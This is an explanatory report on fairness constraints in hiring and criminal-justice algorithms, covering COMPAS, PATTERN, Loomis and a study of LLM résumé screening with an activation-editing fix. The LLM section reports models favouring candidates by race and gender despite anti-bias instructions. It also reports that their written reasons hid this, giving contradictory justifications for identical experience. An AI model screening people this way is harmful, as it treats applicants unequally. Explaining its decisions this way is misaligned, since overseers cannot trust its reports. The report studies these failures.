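None of the required figures shows whether or how a model was corrected. A ratio of 0.95 could come from a model that never had a gap, from one with a heavy penalty on the gap, or from a tool too poor at its task to tell candidates apart. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this last problem the "Illusion of Neutrality". The same paper describes an experiment in which developers equalised the rates of favourable outcomes in their hiring data. The resulting models looked unbiased, but a disparity of ten percentage points reappeared once the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data.

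Comparing one year's audit with the next doesn't show whether a correction was made either. The audits often don't identify the version of the tool, so a higher impact ratio could reflect a new fairness constraint, different applicants or a different employer's data. The city could fix much of this problem by requiring vendors to report the ratio before and after any correction, along with the number of candidates whose results changed.

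Evidence on compliance is discouraging. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no enforcement action. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* is named for this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported significant gaps in the city's enforcement, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). They also describe Illinois rules, in force since January 2026, that require employers to disclose their use of AI and prohibit using it to discriminate.

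### Language models that screen applicants

Employers increasingly use large language models to read résumés. These models have no separate field for race or sex that a developer could delete, but they can infer both from a name, a pronoun or a college. The usual correction is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions on real résumés from information technology workers. They gave each model copies of the same résumé, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The qualifications were identical, so any difference in interview rates is an effect of the name or pronoun.

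With a simple prompt and an instruction against bias, the models treated candidates almost equally across race and gender. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the careers page. Gaps appeared in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the instructions stayed the same. With Meta's details, the racial gap averaged between 6 and 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures may not describe current products.

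The companies' statements about diversity don't seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted those statements from Meta's text.

The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronoun changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model described the candidate's government and military experience as transferable when the name suggested a Black woman, but gave the same experience as a reason for rejection when the name suggested a White man.

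### Finding and neutralising a direction

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations for texts about men and women differ on average, and the difference between the averages gives a direction that encodes gender. The edit works as follows:

1. Collect activations for invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which the people differ by gender.
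2. Subtract the women's average from the men's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint.

The last step is

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with equal standard deviations, and the averages are (5, 4) for men and (2, 0) for women. The difference is (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The men's average lies at 6.2 along this direction and the women's at 1.2, which puts the midpoint at 3.7. A résumé with the activation (4, 5) lies at 6.4, so the edit moves it back by 2.7, to (2.38, 2.84). Anything the activation encodes at right angles to u stays the same.

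The researchers did the same for race and applied both edits at every layer. They used four open models because they needed access to the models' internals. The table shows Black candidates' interview rate minus White candidates', in percentage points, averaged over four anti-bias instructions. The realistic prompt uses Meta's details. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

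| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, edited model | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |

The edit also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using different data. In Mistral, it turned a 7.6-point gap in favour of candidates from historically Black colleges into a one-point gap against them.

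Averages can hide larger gaps under individual instructions. Under one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still chose women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men. The edit's effect on the quality of hiring is also unknown, because MMLU doesn't measure how well a model chooses employees and the résumés came with no record of job performance.

### What the edit explains about one decision

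The group averages show that the edit closed the gap in very different ways. These are the interview rates, in percent, with the realistic prompt:

| Model | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 33.2 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 66.9 | 58.6 | 67.1 |

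Mistral's gap closed almost entirely because Black candidates received fewer interviews. With Gemma-3 12B, many more candidates of both races received interviews. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such shifts, can't explain most of Gemma's increase. Raising White candidates' rate to match Black candidates' would have increased the overall interview rate by about 5 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more likely to select candidates of either race.

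So a changed decision doesn't prove that race or gender affected the original one. To find out, an employer can run the same résumé through both models with a man's name and a woman's name. Suppose the candidate is a man:

| Original model, man's name | Original model, woman's name | Edited model, either name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject | interview | interview | His name had counted against him |
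| interview | reject | reject | His name had helped him |
| reject | reject | interview | The edit made the model more lenient |

The employer should repeat the test with several wordings of the prompt. Mistral's racial gap ranged from 4 to 15 points depending on the anti-bias instruction in the prompt, so a single set of four runs could give a misleading result.

The distance that the edit moves an activation is a poor substitute for this test. It measures how strongly the model associates a résumé with a group, but a strong association may have no influence on the decision. The edit also doesn't explain why the model prefers one candidate's experience to another's. A rejected candidate would need a separate explanation, and the model's own written reasons are not reliable enough to provide it.

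Tools for checking individual decisions are starting to appear. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes one that runs alongside an employer's existing applicant software. The paper notes that popular fairness toolkits work mainly at the group level. An employer that pays for access to a commercial model usually can't edit the model's activations, but can swap the names on a sample of résumés and count how many decisions change.

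## Use in criminal justice

American courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence people and when to let prisoners out. A typical tool adds up points for facts such as age and past arrests to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) describes how tools for parole and probation often also assess needs such as drug treatment. The favourable decision here is a low score. Researchers in this field usually call a high-risk rating "positive", so a false positive is someone who gets a high rating but doesn't reoffend.

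There is no public record of a court system that tells defendants how a fairness constraint changed their scores. The most informative accounts come from researchers and from official reviews of a federal prison tool.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to analyse COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to be mistakenly rated medium or high, according to the summary in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* White defendants who went on to reoffend had received low ratings almost twice as often as Black defendants who reoffended.

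According to Massive Science, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was working as intended and that Black defendants scored higher because they had a higher rate of rearrest. The scores were also calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of White and 61% of Black defendants who scored seven were rearrested.

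Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose a tool gives only two ratings, and each rating means the same risk in two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating (60% rearrested) | 60 people | 30 people |
| Low rating (20% rearrested) | 40 people | 70 people |
| High ratings among those not rearrested | 24 of 56 (43%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
| Low ratings among those rearrested | 8 of 44 (18%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |

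The error rates differ because 44% of group A and 32% of group B are rearrested. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) explains ProPublica's result the same way. The dispute was therefore mostly about which kind of equality a court should want.

### Explaining a constraint by its consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked what would happen if Broward County imposed a fairness constraint on pretrial detention. They assume that detaining any defendant does the same amount of harm, equivalent to c violent crimes. As in lending, the best unconstrained rule uses a single threshold, detaining every defendant whose probability of committing a violent crime is at least c. Each of the three constraints they study requires thresholds that differ by race. In their example of such a rule, the county detains White defendants with a probability of at least 0.1 and Black defendants with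 a probability of at least 0.2.

To estimate the consequences, they used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants and trained a logistic regression that did not use race to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every version of the rule detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The table compares the results of each constraint with those of a single threshold for everyone, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

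| What must be equal across races | Thresholds | Detainees who are "low risk" | Rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share detained (demographic parity) | one per race | 17% | 9% |
| Share detained among people who would not commit a violent crime | one per race | 14% | 7% |
| Share detained among people with similar numbers of past convictions | one per race in each of four conviction bands | 10% | 4% |

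"Low risk" means that the single threshold would have released the defendant. That threshold detained 40% of Black and 18% of White defendants, which implies that about 545 of every 1,000 defendants were Black. To detain 30% of each race, the county would have to change about 110 decisions for every 1,000 defendants, releasing about 55 more Black defendants and detaining about 55 more White defendants.

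This is a good example of how to explain a constraint. It compares the constraint with a clear baseline, keeps the number of detainees fixed, and describes the effect in terms of jail and crime, which matter more to the public than a model's accuracy.

The term "low-risk" can mislead, because these detainees are the riskiest of the White defendants whom the single threshold would release, and many of them may be close to that threshold. A percentage rise in crime can also sound large when the number of additional crimes is small. If 70 of the 700 people released would have been arrested for a violent crime anyway, a 9% rise means about six more arrests.

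The results also depend on the county detaining 30% of defendants. It could instead reach parity by detaining 18% of each race, which would release about 120 more Black defendants per 1,000 without detaining anyone new. Violent crime would probably rise further, but this would avoid the objection that the constraint puts low-risk people in jail.

### Replies to the Broward County study

Corbett-Davies and colleagues favour a single threshold partly for legal reasons. With separate thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky White one. Such a rule would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts use to decide whether a government may classify people by race.

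Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that a single threshold doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose 20% of each race would reoffend and the threshold is 30%. An official who wants to release every White defendant could sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but give every White defendant a score of 20%. The scores would be calibrated, yet the rule would detain only Black defendants. The researchers have no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately, but a careless developer who left out useful information could produce a similar effect.

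In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) questions how officials respond to a high score. Mayson argues that predictions can't justify detention if racial distortion makes them unreliable, and that officials should respond to reliable predictions with support instead of restraint wherever possible. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they suggest community supervision as a way to make mistakes less harmful.

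In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) argues that debates about algorithmic fairness narrow the questions people ask about justice. Green also argues that the conflict between fairness measures reflects a deeper conflict between ideas of equality, and that it calls for structural reform. The Broward County estimates can't settle that argument because they cover only the immediate effects of detention and take existing differences in risk as given.

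### What the COMPAS data can show

Researchers have used ProPublica's data to test many of the methods for imposing and explaining fairness constraints, including the COMMOD correction and the fair rule lists. The data are a poor guide to how those methods would work in court.

The main problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Suppose 40% of both races reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the Black reoffenders and 50% of the White ones. The data would show rearrest rates of 30% and 20%. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would satisfy equalized odds on these data, yet it would give a high rating to a larger share of Black reoffenders than White ones. Explaining the constraint's effects would not reveal this disparity, because the explanation relies on the same arrest labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the problem smaller for violent crime, where the racial distribution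 of people arrested resembles that of the offenders victims report.

ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes. To measure rearrest within two years, it should have dropped everyone the county had scored too recently for a full follow-up, but it dropped only those who had not been rearrested. If 100 people were scored too recently and 30 of them had already been rearrested, ProPublica would keep those 30 and drop the other 70, which makes reoffending look more common than it was.

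Critics also point to errors in the recorded race of defendants and racial bias in the features. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises these criticisms and accepts them, but still uses the COMPAS data for comparison with earlier work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because results without context could mislead the wider debate about criminal justice.

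Even the unfairness in the data may depend on the model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models had very different error rates for each group, but combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. In an experiment with one baseline, a constraint could therefore appear to remove a gap that arose partly by chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the Broward County study, where the single threshold detained 32% of Black and 14% of White defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime. The two studies used different models, and the Broward County study predicted only violent rearrest.

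Finally, the results usually reported don't measure how a fairness constraint affects judges' decisions. When Anderson and Visweswaran imposed equalized odds on COMPAS data, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points for three types of model and by nine points for a neural network. Those figures don't show whom a judge would have jailed or for how long.

### Giving a risk tool access to race

*Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020) compared three ways of adjusting the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment. The study used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and White people under federal supervision and predicted arrest for a violent crime. The first approach left race out, the second ("blinding") tried to remove the influence race has through other features, and the third gave the algorithm access to race.

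All the versions predicted about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between score and race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. With equal numbers in each group, a correlation of 0.21 means the groups' average scores differ by about 0.43 standard deviations. A report that gave only accuracy would hide large differences in how the three approaches treat the groups.

Skeem and Lowenkamp found that, for one tool and one outcome, a model with access to race could have the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) had earlier traced most of the racial difference in the tool's scores to criminal history. Lowenkamp advised against using the tool for sentencing or release without further research, because its developers had not designed it for those decisions.

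A developer can use race to set different cut-offs or feature weights for each group. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* calls this approach "tracks". In the essay's example, two defendants each have two convictions for drug possession and six points from other features. Each conviction adds two points on the White track but only one on the Black track, because police disproportionately target Black Americans for drug arrests. The White defendant scores 10, which means high risk, and the Black defendant scores 8.

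The tracks are easier to justify to a defendant than a higher cut-off for everyone in one group, because they correct a particular kind of evidence. They can also be checked by scoring the same record on both tracks. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that tracks may be lawful where separate cut-offs are not, partly because race affects the result less directly. The essay argues in response that race alone explains the different results for the two defendants in the example, so tracks probably count as unequal treatment too, though they might still survive strict scrutiny.

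### Revisions to the federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk tool for federal prisons and review it every year. The tool, PATTERN, affects how quickly prisoners can earn time credits towards early release. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities. Those with a minimum or low rating earn another five days if their risk doesn't rise over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 such days, the extra credit raises the total from 120 days to 180.

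The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN predicted reoffending reasonably well, with an AUROC between 0.745 and 0.776. But its general tool, which covers almost all rearrests and returns to prison, overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people, who were more likely to reoffend at the same score. PATTERN therefore lacks the equal calibration that Northpointe's defenders could cite for COMPAS.

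The department has revised PATTERN twice in ways that bear on race:

- **New weights.** An earlier review found errors in how the tool scored and coded its items, so the department rebuilt it as version 1.3 and adopted that version in April 2022. Consultants also tested the original 2019 data and found a similar racial pattern. The 2024 review concludes that the new version "neither exacerbated nor solved" the problem.
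- **New cut-offs.** In the same month, the attorney general changed the scores that separate the general tool's risk categories. The review reports that this reduced the tool's racial impact.

The new cut-offs are the same for every race, although men and women have separate tools. A man who scores 39 on the general tool is now rated low, and one who scores 40 is rated medium. Moving a cut-off changes who can earn extra credits but not anyone's score, so it can't correct the overprediction. The change is easy to explain, though, because a prisoner can compare one score with the old and new cut-offs. The comparison should cover both the general and violent tools, since a prisoner needs a low enough rating on each to earn the extra credits.

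The department also hopes to train PATTERN on reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might reduce the racial differences. In 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on the necessary data, but the 2024 review gave no completion date.

More recent publications don't report a solution. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) retested the tool's racial neutrality in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, though Labrecque and Hester were also the department's consultants. *Six Years of the First Step Act* (Resch, 2026) describes persistent disparities in federal data for 2024. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office to oversee time credits, but its announcement doesn't mention revising PATTERN.

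### What courts tell defendants

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how little a defendant may learn about a commercial tool. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis could check his answers to 21 questions about his criminal history, but not how COMPAS weighed them, because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret.

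The court held that judges may consider COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports to judges that contain COMPAS scores must warn that:

- the company has kept its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
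- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population
- the developer intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing

A judge who reads the warning about minorities learns that a disparity may exist, but not whether the developer tried to correct it or what this defendant's score would have been with a different correction.

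The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would raise men's scores. The state said that it scored everyone in the same way and then compared men with men and women with women, which would lower men's scores relative to women's if men's raw scores are generally higher. For example, a raw score that 30% of men and 10% of women exceed would put a man at the 70th percentile and a woman at the 90th.

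The court approved the use of sex without deciding which account was right. It reasoned that including sex makes predictions more accurate. That reasoning fits Loomis's account better than the state's. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

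### How judges use the scores

Even a good explanation of a risk score doesn't show how much the score influenced the sentence. The trial judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but outsiders can't test it. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022) lists uncertainty about risk tools' effect on judges among the main concerns about these tools.

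Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite two field trials. In Philadelphia, a tool reduced the burden on people under supervision without significantly increasing reoffending. In Virginia, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and those released posed less risk on average. Both trials tested the introduction of a tool, so they don't show how judges would respond to a fairness constraint.

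That response could change the result considerably. Suppose Broward County adopts demographic parity, and its new recommendations are to release 55 more Black defendants and detain 55 more White defendants per 1,000. If judges follow 80% of the new recommendations to detain but only 40% of those to release, they will jail 44 more White defendants and release only 22 more Black defendants. The county would detain 22 more people overall, and the detention rates for Black and White defendants would still differ by about eight percentage points.
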